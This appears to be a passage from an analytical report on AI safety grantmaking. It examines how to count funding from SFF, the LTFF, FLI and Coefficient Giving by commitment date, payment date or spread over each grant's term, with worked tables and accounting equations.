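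SFF's 2026 total will probably keep changing. Manifund reports that SFF cut the main round's total from $64.58 million to $63.13 million within about two weeks of announcing it. Results from three themed rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement are due in November, at $2 million to $4 million each. These could raise the year's total to between $70 million and $76 million, although little of the increase will be for AI safety. Ordinary rounds also fund other causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts AI's share at about $29 million of $34.33 million.

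The total on the chart rose 75% between 2021 and 2025, or about 15% a year, and then 83% from 2025 to 2026. The amount Tallinn backed hardly changed, going from $34.33 million of recommendations in 2025 to $34.10 million in the 2026 main round. The other $29.03 million in that round came from Moskovitz.

### Tallinn's own list and his pledge

SFF is only one of the ways Tallinn gives money away. In *Jaan Tallinn's Philanthropic Pledge*, he made a public commitment for 2020 to 2024, and he later published an overview of his giving for each of those years. He counts "endpoint grants", meaning money that reaches the organizations doing the work. For 2024 he reported $51 million in endpoint grants and, separately, $2.0 million for administration and software.

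That is $10 million more than SFF's chart shows for 2024, and the gap is wider still because SFF's total includes other donors' money. In a 2024 round for hardware that could enforce rules on how people use AI chips, FLI gave $1.0 million and donor Blake Borgeson gave about $0.4 million. Without those contributions, Tallinn's share is about $39.2 million, so nearly $12 million of the giving he reported is missing from SFF's list. Some of it presumably went through other programs, as the Lightspeed money did in 2023, and some directly to recipients.

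The two records may also put the same grant in different years. Tallinn reported $22 million of endpoint grants for 2021, but noted that $1.9 million of this went to organizations that regrant, including the LTFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund, and that some of it perhaps should not count. SFF's rows for 2021 show $2.8 million from Tallinn to those two funds alone, so he may have counted part of that money in another year. Tallinn's figures are the better guide to how much he gave in total, but only SFF's list lets an analyst sort and check the grants. It therefore makes sense to use SFF's rows and mention the unlisted money beside them.

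His pledge was to make endpoint grants each year worth at least 20,000 ether (ETH), the cryptocurrency of the Ethereum network, at the lowest price of that year. If P(y) is the lowest price in year *y*, then

minimum giving in year *y* = 20,000 × P(y).

The lowest ether price in 2021 was $718.11, which made the minimum $14.4 million. In 2024 it was $2,100, which made the minimum $42 million. Tallinn promised the same quantity of ether in both years, so the 2.9-fold increase came entirely from the price. Every $100 increase in the year's lowest price added $2 million to what he owed. Using the lowest price also protected him, because a one-day crash would lower the minimum for the full year.

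It is hard to tell how much the pledge affected the SFF series. Tallinn gave $7.6 million more than the minimum in 2021 and $9 million more in 2024, so the formula did not determine how much he gave. However, the minimum was 65% of his giving in 2021 and 82% in 2024, when he could not have cut back much without breaking the pledge. His $39.2 million through SFF would not have met the pledge without his other grants. The price of ether may also affect how much he can afford to give, in which case some of the increase would have happened without any pledge.

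Part of the growth in SFF's totals from 2021 to 2024 therefore probably reflects a rising crypto price rather than growing concern about AI or a growing supply of good projects. The pledge ended with 2024. In April 2025 Tallinn said he had set aside at least $10 million for that year's SFF round, which then reached more than three times that sum. So his giving held up without a minimum, though it could now fall without breaking a public promise.

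### The LTFF's small grants

A typical LTFF row records a grant to one person for a few months of work on one project. The fund gave Daniel Filan $23,544 to make twelve more episodes of a podcast about AI safety research, and Vanessa Kosoy $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years of mathematical work on alignment. Some grants go to teams, such as $316,000 for an eight-week program that paired junior researchers with mentors. The database dates each grant only by quarter.

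LTFF managers commonly offered stipends of about 70% of what they expected the person to earn in industry. As salaries in the AI industry rise, the same number of researchers costs the fund more, so a higher total can mean better-paid grantees rather than more of them. The LTFF's rows often state the number of months, which helps separate the rate of pay from the amount of work funded, but most of the other lists give no way to do this.

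The managers also wrote occasional payout reports, which explain some of the grants in prose. The heading of one report mentions only April 2023, but the report covers grants from January 2022 through April 2023. In those sixteen months the managers recommended $13.0 million and paid out $12.16 million across 327 grants. A reader who relied on the heading would assign $12 million to one month, or to 2023, when most of the period fell in 2022.

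Some of the gap between $13.0 million and $12.16 million came from grants that had been approved but not yet paid. The fund's managers had approved a $220,000 stipend for the alignment researcher Alexander Turner, for example, but the fund had not paid it when they wrote the report. Another 52 grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to report publicly on their grants. Most of these anonymous grants were $30,000 or less. They make it harder to match people across funders, but they account for only about a ninth of what the fund paid out.

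The report also casts doubt on a commonly used estimate of the LTFF's giving, Manifund's figure of around $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024. Over those sixteen months the fund paid out at a rate of $9.1 million a year and made about 245 grants a year, compared with Manifund's 100 to 200. Manifund's figures may be a fair average over a longer period, but 2022 was well above them, so a chart that shows the LTFF's giving as flat until 2024 misses a peak and the start of a decline.

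### How the LTFF declined and closed

The decline began with changes in funding. Open Philanthropy had provided about 45% of the LTFF's funding in 2022, and both organizations wanted the fund to become more independent. At the end of that year, as money for this kind of work became scarcer, the managers raised their standard for grants. They estimated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022.

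The fund was still spending about $1 million a month in the spring of 2023, and on 3 July it had $993,000 in reserve. Its managers put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that met the new standard. Open Philanthropy agreed to give $2 for every $1 from small donors for six months, up to $3.5 million.

Applications to the fund rose throughout this period, from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022 and 90 a month in the first part of 2023. Someone looking only at the grants would wrongly conclude that the field was running out of projects.

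The public database lists few LTFF grants after 2024. Manifund found 20 worth $1.2 million for 2025 and 13 worth $0.69 million for 2026. In August 2026 EA Funds replaced the LTFF with the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. The LTFF's outgoing managers said this was partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. A fund inside a large charity can expect legal and reputational caution in these areas, and grants to individuals had always been the core of the LTFF's work.

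Late publication explains a little of the fall. Seven grants from the first quarter of 2026 appeared in the database only that autumn and more than doubled the year's total, which had been $0.3 million two weeks earlier. EA Funds' payout chart shows $1.52 million for 2026, about 2.2 times the database total. If the 2025 figure were incomplete to the same degree, the true 2025 total would be $2.6 million, still less than half of a typical earlier year.

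The stronger reason to treat this as one fund's trouble is that small grants carried on elsewhere:

- BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by November 2026, nearly all of them that year.
- Manifund's own platform, where donors fund projects in public, moved about $6 million in 2025 and $7.05 million in the first ten months of 2026.
- Lightcone Commons, a new program with a process similar to SFF's, expects to grant about $45 million in its first round. Several of the LTFF's former managers are evaluators there.

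The case is weaker because the public figures on LTFF applications end in 2023, so nobody outside the fund can tell whether people were still applying in large numbers in 2025 or had already moved to faster funders. Either way, the money available for small AI safety projects grew while the LTFF shrank. Anyone using the LTFF as a stand-in for grants to individuals would wrongly conclude that this money had shrunk too.

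The closure may even make the fund appear to recover. The LTFF is spending its last $3.7 million, with about $2.8 million going to existing applicants, mostly through the first Lightcone Commons round, and about $0.9 million going to the Transformative AI Fund as a starting grant. If none of that is in the payout chart yet, adding it to the $1.52 million gives about $5.2 million for 2026, close to the total for a normal year before the decline. But most of the money would be going to other grantmakers, and the LTFF no longer accepts applications.

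An analyst who wants an unbroken series could eventually combine the LTFF's grants with those of the new Transformative AI Fund, since both make grants of similar size. Manifund found no Transformative AI Fund grants in the public database on 1 November 2026. This is unsurprising, because the fund had opened less than three months earlier and EA Funds had published nothing for the third quarter. The fund has promised its first quarterly report before the end of the year.

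### FLI's rounds

FLI's grants came in a few rounds with gaps between them. FLI announced about $7 million in 2015, then about $2 million for ten research projects in 2018. In a yearly series, its grants to outside researchers can drop to almost nothing in years without a round, even though earlier grantees may still be spending their money.

FLI received grants during one of these gaps. SFF's list has six rows for it from 2019 and 2020, totaling $640,000. By the second half of 2023, FLI was funding grants on SFF's list. It put about $1.55 million into four of that round's grants, including $769,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. With the $1.0 million for the 2024 hardware round, FLI provided $2.5 million in rows that most people would credit to SFF. Anyone who combines the two lists should look for these grants in FLI's own records to avoid counting them twice.

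FLI's 2025 list has eight grants worth $7.08 million. Three account for 74% of the money: $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, $1.95 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and $1 million to the media company HITRECORD. Dropping or re-dating one of these would change the year's total by up to a third.

FLI also pays for PhD fellowships, but it is not taking applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reviews the program. FLI's only open program is the Digital Media Accelerator, which funds people who make online content about AI risk. FLI does not publish the accelerator's grant sizes, so outsiders cannot estimate its cost from the number of people it supports.

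FLI's listed grants totaled about $7 million in 2015 and $7.08 million in 2025, but the similar totals don't mean that FLI hasn't grown. FLI does much of its work itself, including advocacy and policy research, and its grant lists leave out what it spends on its own staff and campaigns. It also had very different amounts of money in the two years.

### The 2021 gift

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave FLI Shiba Inu cryptocurrency worth about $665 million, roughly three times all the funding SFF has ever organized. If a chart counted the gift as AI safety funding for 2021, its bar would be 33 times as tall as SFF's for that year, and everything else on the chart would be hard to see.

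The $665 million is income to FLI, which may eventually give most of it away in grants, spend it on its own work or hold it for decades. At the 2025 rate of $7.08 million a year, FLI would need about 94 years to give it all away in grants. The dollar value is also uncertain, because it depends on the price of a volatile token on the valuation date, and FLI's actual proceeds depend on when it sold.

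A series of donations to AI safety organizations can reasonably count Buterin's full gift in 2021, with FLI as the recipient, as long as the analyst leaves out every grant that FLI makes from the money. Open Philanthropy's grants to research organizations are also income to those organizations, and analysts count them in the year of the award, before anyone has done the research. Counting the gift this way does not work in a series of grants to people doing AI safety research, because none of them could spend the money in 2021.

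For most purposes it is better to leave the gift out of the yearly bars, mention it in a note, and count FLI's grants when FLI makes them. The drawback is that FLI publishes late. Its page for 2025 came out in July 2026, so its 2025 bar was blank for at least the first half of 2026, and its 2026 grants may not appear until mid-2027.

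## Commitment dates and payment dates

Buterin's gift reached FLI long before FLI could give much of it away. FLI's first grant program, in 2015, raised the same problem on a smaller scale, and is easier to follow because the donors, the organizer and a recipient all wrote about it within a few months.

### FLI's 2015 program

In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, after which Musk announced his $10 million donation. FLI invited research proposals and set aside $6 million of the donation for a first round. Open Philanthropy followed the process closely and concluded that $6 million would not cover all the promising proposals. Around May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million more. The review panel settled the allocations in late June, and Open Philanthropy then fixed its contribution at $1,186,000.

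The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced the results on 1 July. Its *$11M AI safety research program launched* reports that FLI planned to award about $7 million to 37 teams, chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Most projects were due to start by September and would receive funding for up to three years. The $11 million in the title is Musk's full donation plus Open Philanthropy's contribution. FLI kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's money for later grants.

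Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute* (2015), the foundation's entry for Open Philanthropy's contribution, has an award date of August 2015. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), the full explanation of the grant, came out the same month, about two months after the panel meeting. Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015) is a repost of the July press release on FLI's site, dated 28 October. Software that collected page dates would therefore date the awards almost four months late.

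All these dates fall in 2015, so the choice between them doesn't affect a yearly chart. It would affect a half-yearly chart, because the panel decided in late June and FLI announced the awards in July. If FLI had held its conference in July instead of January, the same sequence would have run into 2016.

The yearly chart changes with the amount attached to each date and with the timing of the payments. Musk's donation required FLI to spend it evenly, on $2 million of proposals a year for three years. A three-year project that needs $100,000 a year fits that schedule, but a one-year project that uses $100,000 in the first year leaves the same amount unused in each of the next two. Open Philanthropy explained that it would be hard for FLI to allocate the whole $6 million if it funded any one-year or two-year projects.

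Open Philanthropy's own money had no such schedule, so it could fund the shorter projects. Open Philanthropy also looked for short projects that could be paid over more years, and many of those applicants agreed. This delays the payments but doesn't change the award date.

The table shows the program on a yearly chart under four readings, in millions of dollars.

| What the chart counts | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
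|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors' gifts to FLI, when they promised them | 11.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FLI's awards to the 37 teams, when it announced them | 7.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FLI's payments, on Musk's schedule | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| The teams' work, from September 2015 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

The payments row assumes that Musk's first $2 million and all of Open Philanthropy's money went out in 2015. The last row assumes that every project ran for three years at an even pace. Some were shorter, so the true figure is probably lower for 2018 and higher for 2015 and 2016. The 2015 bar could be anywhere from $0.8 million to $11.2 million, depending on which row is charted. A chart of commitments shows nothing for the program in 2016, although that was the first full year of work for most of the researchers.

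AI Impacts, a small research project on the future of AI, was one of the recipients. In *New funding for AI Impacts*, Grace (2015) reported $49,310 from FLI for a year of work starting that September. A chart by award date puts all of it in 2015, while a chart by time worked puts about $16,400 in 2015 and $32,900 in 2016. However, Grace wrote on 4 July, two months before the funded year began, that the project no longer urgently needed support, so the promise of money had already changed its position.

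The 2015 documents don't show how much FLI finally paid, because they predate most of the payments. FLI listed each sum as "recommended". Grace described the $7 million as already "distributed", although her own grant was for a year that had not started. Some of the planned money may never have been paid, for example if a project ended early or a university rejected FLI's terms. FLI capped overhead at 15%, and Open Philanthropy noted that some applicants were unsure whether to negotiate this with their institutions.

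The $7.2 million is therefore a good figure for what FLI and its donors committed to the 37 teams, and probably a slight overestimate of what the teams received. What happened to the $4 million that FLI held back is less certain. FLI's 2018 round gave out about $2 million. Even if all of that came from Musk's donation, about $2 million of the money held back would not appear in either round.

### The 2025 SFF round

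Ten years later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund published the payment status of a whole round in one announcement. It broke down the $34.33 million it had recommended in enough detail to compute "2025 funding" in five ways.

| What counts as 2025 funding | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended money already paid | $6.15m | Speculation Grants, up to the size of the final recommendation |
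| All money already paid | $6.74m | Also $0.59m of Speculation Grants above the final recommendation |
| Money paid or due without conditions | $25.21m | Also $18.47m that SFF had recommended and not yet paid |
| All recommendations | $34.33m | Also $9.71m of matching money, but not the $0.59m |
| Everything SFF expected to pay | $34.92m | All of the above |

The highest figure is 5.7 times the lowest. SFF's own chart uses the highest, rounded to $35 million.

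SFF paid the $0.59 million, but its rows leave it out. If a Speculation Grant is larger than the final recommendation, the recipient keeps the larger sum. The Secure AI Project, for example, had $520,000 from Speculators and a final recommendation of $383,000, and SFF's homepage lists only the $383,000. Seven organizations were in this position. These cases have little effect on the total, but they show that an SFF row can be too low as well as too high.

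The matching money matters more. Each recipient chose its own matching rate, from 25 cents to $4 per outside dollar, and a deadline for raising the outside money. SFF lists 29 of these pledges, worth $8.83 million. The other $0.88 million is matching money that Speculators had awarded earlier.

| Deadline for outside donations | Pledges | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 4 | $1.88m |
| 31 March 2026 | 7 | $2.00m |
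| 30 June 2026 | 7 | $2.40m |
| 30 September 2026 | 11 | $2.55m |

Nearly four-fifths of the pledged money could therefore arrive in 2026, though every row has a 2025 label.

To claim all $8.83 million, the 29 recipients needed to raise about $15.4 million from other donors. Four of them (the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Effective Institutions Project, FAR AI and Lightcone Infrastructure) chose the lowest rate, so they had to raise $9.1 million of that to collect $2.27 million. An organization that expects large donations anyway can choose a low rate at little risk. Whether the condition was a real obstacle depends on how much these four would have raised without it, which can't be determined from the rates alone.

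SFF's software gave applicants a higher evaluation if they accepted a matching pledge instead of an ordinary grant, to reflect the outside money that the pledge might attract. Some recommendations in the 2025 total are therefore larger because they are conditional. SFF's homepage lists the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1,607,000, one of the largest recommendations of the round, entirely as matching money.

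By mid-November 2026 every deadline had passed, but the Survival and Flourishing Fund still listed the 2025 pledges as conditional, even though it had updated other parts of those rows, such as by splitting a University of Toronto grant between Toronto and the University of Michigan. The rows don't show which recipients raised the money, so it is best to chart about $25.2 million as firm and $9.7 million as a separate, conditional block.

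The Survival and Flourishing Fund also publishes recommendations that have no committed funding. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) suggests grants beyond what Tallinn agreed to fund, in the hope that other donors will take them up. These belong in neither a commitment series nor a payment series until a donor takes them up.

Through the first half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced each round's "total funding distributed". From the second half of that year, it announced funding "expected to be distributed". Both kinds of total accompanied newly finalized recommendations, so the change probably reflects more careful wording, and analysts should not treat the older totals as records of payments.

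### Promises that shrink or disappear

A recommendation can also lose its funding after publication. In October 2026, SFF withdrew its recommendation for the alignment researcher John Wentworth. According to Manifund, SFF said it had learned of public statements by him that it found objectionable and contrary to its values, and that the funders would not pay the rest of the money.

Removing his row correctly took the unpaid part out of the total, but it also took out a 2026 Speculation Grant that he had already received. A payment series should include that grant, but an analyst who relies on the current list has no way to know it exists. His $258,000 recommendation from 2025 is still on the homepage.

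The withdrawal came during the two weeks in which the round's total fell by about $1.4 million, or 2%. Manifund does not itemize the drop. To explain all of it, Wentworth's 2026 recommendation would have had to be more than five times his 2025 one, so other recommendations probably changed too. A 2% revision hardly shows on a chart, but SFF made it within weeks of publication, when most of the round's money may still have been unpaid.

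Less formal promises are riskier to count as funding. In 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote a letter of intent to the Nya Dagbladet Foundation in Sweden, which had proposed a media project. While running checks, FLI later found information suggesting that the foundation did not share its values, and in November 2022 it told the foundation that there would be no grant. Open Philanthropy's equally informal message to FLI in May 2015 led to a grant larger than the minimum mentioned in the message. An early statement of intent is useful evidence of what a funder is considering, but it should not count toward the totals until the funder names and approves a sum.

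Some donors attach conditions to a whole fund. When Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026, its tentative list of donors for the first round included $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others gave $10 million. The others on the list came to about $14.3 million, at least $5 million of it from two anonymous donors whom the program's site no longer lists. Without those two, the others would total $9.3 million, and if Tallinn applied his condition strictly, the $0.7 million shortfall could have cost the round his $10 million. This probably didn't happen, since the program expects to grant about $45 million, but anyone adding up the launch list would have counted all of the money as equally certain.

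Prizes are even more uncertain. SFF's operating company is offering $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies, with outside supervision. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, and a further $5 million if other funders put in $2 for every $1 of it. Paying out $20 million would therefore require $10 million from other funders and a qualifying inspection. The prize has no deadline, so the promise could stay open for years without being paid or cancelled.

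### How the two series fit together

One equation connects a funder's commitments to its payments:

Uₜ = Uₜ₋₁ + Cₜ − Pₜ − Xₜ

Here Uₜ is the money the funder has promised but not yet paid at the end of year *t*, Cₜ is its new commitments during the year, Pₜ is its payments, and Xₜ is its cancellations. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for every funder in every year as long as each dollar goes in the right term.

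SFF's 2025 round gives a simple test, if its recommendations count as commitments. Taken on its own, the round started with nothing unpaid. SFF expected to pay $34.92 million and had already paid $6.74 million, leaving $28.18 million unpaid. That equals the $18.47 million of pending money plus the $9.71 million of matching money. Any pledge left unclaimed would count as a cancellation when its deadline passed. If nobody claimed the matching money, cancellations would total $9.71 million, and SFF would pay $25.21 million in all.

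Moving the terms around shows what separates the two series in any year:

Cₜ − Pₜ = (Uₜ − Uₜ₋₁) + Xₜ

Commitments exceed payments by the increase in unpaid promises plus any cancellations. Funders eventually pay or cancel their promises, so over many years total payments fall short of total commitments mainly by the amount cancelled.

Public lists supply at most one of the four terms, something close to Cₜ. Even that figure changes when a funder cancels a grant by deleting its row, because the deletion lowers the commitments recorded for the original year. Careful accounting would keep the original year's total and record the cancellation in the later year. The change can be detected only by comparing the current list with a saved copy of the older one.

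### When the series diverge most

Fast growth drives the two apart even when every grant is sound. Suppose a funder pays a share *s* of each year's commitments in the same year and the rest in the next, with no cancellations. Payments in year *t* are then Pₜ = sCₜ + (1 − s)Cₜ₋₁. If commitments grew by a factor *g* from the year before, dividing by Cₜ gives

Pₜ / Cₜ = s + (1 − s) / g.

If a funder pays half of each grant in the year it commits the money and half in the next, its payments equal its commitments when commitments are flat. Payments are 75% of commitments in a year when commitments double and 67% when they triple. If commitments halve, payments are 150% of commitments, because the funder is still paying half of the previous year's larger total.

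The gap between commitments and payments can be large. Coefficient Giving's reported commitments are $351 million for 2025 and a projected $1 billion or more for 2026. Taking $1 billion for 2026, if it paid half of each year's commitments in the same year and half in the next, it would pay about $676 million in 2026 and enter 2027 owing $500 million. If it paid 90% in the same year, it would pay about $935 million and owe $100 million. Nobody outside the organization knows the actual mix, but paying half in the same year is plausible for large grants paid in instalments, and paying 90% is plausible for small grants to US nonprofits, which usually get their money within weeks.

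Commitments made in 2026 therefore help predict spending in 2027. A researcher who sees $1 billion of commitments should not assume that recipients can spend it all this year. If commitments fell in 2027, recipients' funding would not fall by the full amount at once.

Conditional grants create another kind of gap between commitments and payments, because some of the money may never be paid. In SFF's 2025 round, matching money was 28% of the recommended total, so the uncertainty about the final payments was large even though the round involved a single wealthy donor who has kept earlier promises.

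The worst case is the failure of a funder. The FTX Future Fund, which depended on the fortune of a cryptocurrency exchange's founder, announced large sums in 2022 before the exchange collapsed that November. In the equation, a collapse moves much of Uₜ₋₁ into Xₜ in a single year. A chart of commitments still shows the money as if it had arrived unless someone revises it. A later section covers the fund's unpaid promises.

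### What tax returns can add

US charities file a public annual return, Form 990, which is the obvious place to look for actual payments. For FLI's 2015 program, the returns for 2015 to 2018 would be the best available check on the $7.2 million, though they have several limits.

A charity must list each US organization to which it granted more than $5,000 in the year. For grants abroad, it gives the region, purpose and amount without the recipient's name. The largest award FLI announced in 2015 was $1.5 million for a research center under the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford. If FLI paid Oxford directly, an analyst would have to identify that grant by its size and purpose.

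A charity's Form 990 may record grant commitments rather than payments. Many charities use accrual accounting, which records income and costs when they arise instead of when cash moves. Under US accounting rules, such a charity counts an unconditional promise in full in the year it makes the promise, so a three-year grant can appear entirely in its first year on the return, as it does in a grant database. The charity counts a conditional promise only when the recipient meets the condition, so an unclaimed matching pledge would not appear on the return.

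Private foundations, which usually get their money from one person or family, file a different return, Form 990-PF. It is much more useful because it separates grants paid during the year from grants approved for future payment, which are close to Pₜ and Uₜ in the equation. Good Ventures Foundation files this form, so readers can check some of Open Philanthropy's older grants against it. But part of Open Philanthropy's money went through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, whose return combines the grants of many donors without naming the donor behind each one. SFF also has an account there. Tallinn's personal giving would appear on a charity's return only if it passed through that charity.

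Tax returns filed by grant recipients have similar gaps. They show a charity's total donations, but the public copy omits most donors' names. Companies do not file Form 990, and neither do most foreign organizations. Many small projects also have a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives money on their behalf. Ashgro, Inc. was the only receiving charity for seven of SFF's 2025 recommendations and one of the receiving charities for an eighth, so its return would combine all of them with its other projects.

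Returns also arrive late. A charity whose financial year ends in December must file by 15 May but can extend that to 15 November, so some returns for 2025 were still not due in the autumn of 2026. Returns are useful for correcting a chart's figures from several years ago, especially for a funder with a few large US grantees, but they are a poor measure of current growth.

### Choosing a series

Commitment dates are useful for studying what funders want. Open Philanthropy named risks from AI as a priority cause in March 2015 and settled its contribution to FLI's program in June, so a chart of commitments shows the contribution in the same year that the priority was named. If FLI had paid out that money over three years, a chart of payments would have shown the new priority only gradually, and would have kept showing it through 2017 even if Open Philanthropy had dropped the priority in 2016.

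Payment data is useful for questions about what recipients can spend, such as how many researchers the field could employ in a given year. The main drawback is that payments alone understate what recipients of firm grants can safely plan to do, because organizations also act on promises. In July 2015, AI Impacts could plan a year of work based on a grant for the following September, and a lab with a signed three-year agreement can hire before the second instalment arrives.

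That argument does not apply to conditional money. When SFF announced its 2025 recommendations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had until the end of the year to raise a dollar for every dollar pledged to it. A manager in that position could sensibly use the pledge to set a fundraising target, but not to budget a new employee's salary.

Since the public lists rarely show payments, most analysts will have to start from commitments. For each grant, they can still record the firm amount, the conditional amount with its deadline, and the amount already paid if the funder gives it. The $500,000 pledge to the AI Futures Project, for example, would be a conditional entry with a deadline of 30 June 2026. It should stay out of the payment series until the project or SFF confirms that outside donors gave enough to claim it.

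## Grants that cover several years

Funders' lists rarely show when a recipient got its money, but many entries include the grant's intended length. An analyst can use that length to divide the grant over the years it covers. This gives a rough substitute for payment data and removes some of the biggest jumps from a yearly chart.

The five-year grant that the outside tally counts entirely in 2021 went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a Berkeley research center led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists the grant as $11,955,246, awarded in January 2021, with a note that the amount changed in April 2024. The grant is almost as large as the average yearly increase in funding in the tally's chart, about $13 million.

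CHAI already had funding when it received its five-year grant in 2021. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records $5,555,550 over five years to launch the center, and Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)* records another $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdocs. If an analyst counts each grant in full in its award year, a chart of CHAI's funding has large bars in 2016 and 2021, a tiny one in 2019, and nothing in any other year. Funding then appears to fall to zero in 2022, one year into the five-year grant.

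### Dividing a grant over its term

A *spread series* is a yearly series in which each grant is divided evenly over the years it is meant to cover. Months work better than years, because few grants start on 1 January. If grant *i* is worth aᵢ dollars and lasts Tᵢ months, of which mᵢ(y) fall in year *y*, the total for that year is

S(y) = Σ aᵢ × mᵢ(y) / Tᵢ.

CHAI's 2021 grant averages about $199,000 a month over 60 months. The table counts the award month as the first month of each grant and gives amounts in millions of dollars.

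| Year | Counted by award year | Spread over the term |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5.56 | 0.46 |
| 2017 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2018 | 0 | 1.11 |
| 2019 | 0.20 | 1.13 |
| 2020 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 2021 | 11.96 | 3.12 |
| 2022 to 2025, each year | 0 | 2.39 |

Both columns add up to about $17.7 million. The spread column is much closer to what a research center with a steady staff would need, but it still has a bump in 2021. The 2016 grant should have lasted through July 2021 and the renewal came that January, so the method counts both grants for seven months. If CHAI started using the renewal only when the first grant ended, the 2021 figure would be $1.7 million, and the last $1.4 million would fall in 2026.

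### Three recent grants

The same arithmetic has a much larger effect on recent grants, such as three from Coefficient Giving: $28,675,000 over three years for FAR.AI (FAR AI in older rows), dated September 2025; $68 million over three years for Epoch AI; and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving announced the last two in September 2026 without giving starting months, but its phrase "the next two years" for Redwood suggests a September start. Epoch AI's *Funders*, its list of donors, dates the first money to October.

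That list shows only $22,732,096 for October 2026, almost exactly a third of $68 million, so this is probably the first of three yearly instalments. Anyone who mistook it for the whole grant and divided it by three would count only a ninth of the real grant each year.

Taking Redwood's grant as $70 million, the table shows the results in millions of dollars, with small differences from rounding.

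| Year | FAR.AI | Epoch AI | Redwood | Spread total | Total by award year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 28.7 |
| 2026 | 9.6 | 5.7 | 11.7 | 26.9 | 138.0 |
| 2027 | 9.6 | 22.7 | 35.0 | 67.2 | 0 |
| 2028 | 6.4 | 22.7 | 23.3 | 52.4 | 0 |
| 2029 | 0 | 17.0 | 0 | 17.0 | 0 |

Counted by award year, grants to these three organizations have a very large total in 2026 and zero in 2027, but 2027 is the highest year when the grants are spread over their terms. The FAR.AI and Redwood grants both end in August 2028, so if Coefficient Giving renews them on time, the award-year chart will spike again in 2028 even if neither organization's budget grows.

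The totals after 2027 leave out every grant the funder has yet to make, so their decline is not a forecast. A chart should stop the spread line at the last complete year, or label the later years as money already promised.

The 2026 total for these three grants depends heavily on the starting month. If each term began three months later, the total would drop from $26.9 million to $12.5 million. The cruder method of giving the award year a full year's share, as in the earlier BlueDot Impact example, gives $67.2 million instead of $26.9 million. The starting month matters less in a longer series because it doesn't change the amounts for a grant's middle years.

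An even split is also an approximation, because organizations tend to increase their spending over the term of a large grant. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI announced that it would go from 15 researchers to more than 30 over the next year, start a governance team, and support more than 20 fellows a year. The announcement came out in January, four months after the date on the Coefficient Giving grant, so FAR.AI had probably spent much less than the $3.2 million in the table by the end of 2025 and will probably spend more than the table shows near the end of the term. An analyst could assign more of the grant to later years, but would need the recipient's budget to know how much more.

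### What happens under steady growth

How much lower is a spread series than a series of commitments? For a funder whose giving grows steadily, there is an exact answer. Suppose commitments grow at a continuous rate *g* and every grant lasts *T* years. The money that recipients can use today comes from grants made over the past *T* years, and each of those grants supplies 1/T of its value per year. If the funder is committing C dollars a year now, it was committing C × e^(−gu) dollars a year *u* years ago. Averaging that over the past *T* years gives

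S = C × (1 − e^(−gT)) / (gT).

If commitments double every year, *g* is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. With three-year grants, gT is about 2.08 and e^(−gT) is one-eighth, so S is 0.875/2.08, or 42%, of C. The table gives the percentage for other cases.

| Term of every grant | Commitments grow 25% a year | Commitments double yearly | Commitments triple yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | 72% | 61% |
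| 2 years | 81% | 54% | 40% |
| 3 years | 73% | 42% | 29% |
| 5 years | 60% | 28% | 18% |

With no growth, the figure is 100% for any term, because old grants supply exactly as much as new ones add.

The spread total is the same percentage of the commitments total each year, so both series grow at the same rate. Two people who use the different methods will agree that funding doubles every year but disagree about whether it has reached $100 million or $42 million. The spread curve is the commitments curve moved to the right, by about 15 months if the grants last three years and funding doubles yearly.

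The result holds only if growth has been steady for at least *T* years. Just after a funder starts making long grants, its spread series grows faster than its commitments, because there are few older grants to count. This is why the spread total for FAR.AI, Epoch AI and Redwood rises more than eightfold from 2025 to 2026 while their commitments rise less than fivefold. Any series that starts in 2015 has the same problem in its first few years, unless it includes earlier grants that were still running.

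### When giving stops growing

Actual giving doesn't grow steadily. This example uses Coefficient Giving's own AI totals of $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and, for simplicity, exactly $1 billion for 2026. If every grant lasts three years and the awards fall evenly through each year, then on average a sixth of each year's commitments belongs to the award year, a third to each of the next two years, and a sixth to the fourth. Spreading the commitments this way gives about $347 million for 2026. That includes a share of the outside tally's $46 million for 2023, which may have a narrower scope but hardly affects the result. The 2026 figure would be $468 million with two-year grants and $676 million with one-year grants. All three figures are probably too high, because Coefficient Giving made so many of its 2026 commitments in the second half of the year.

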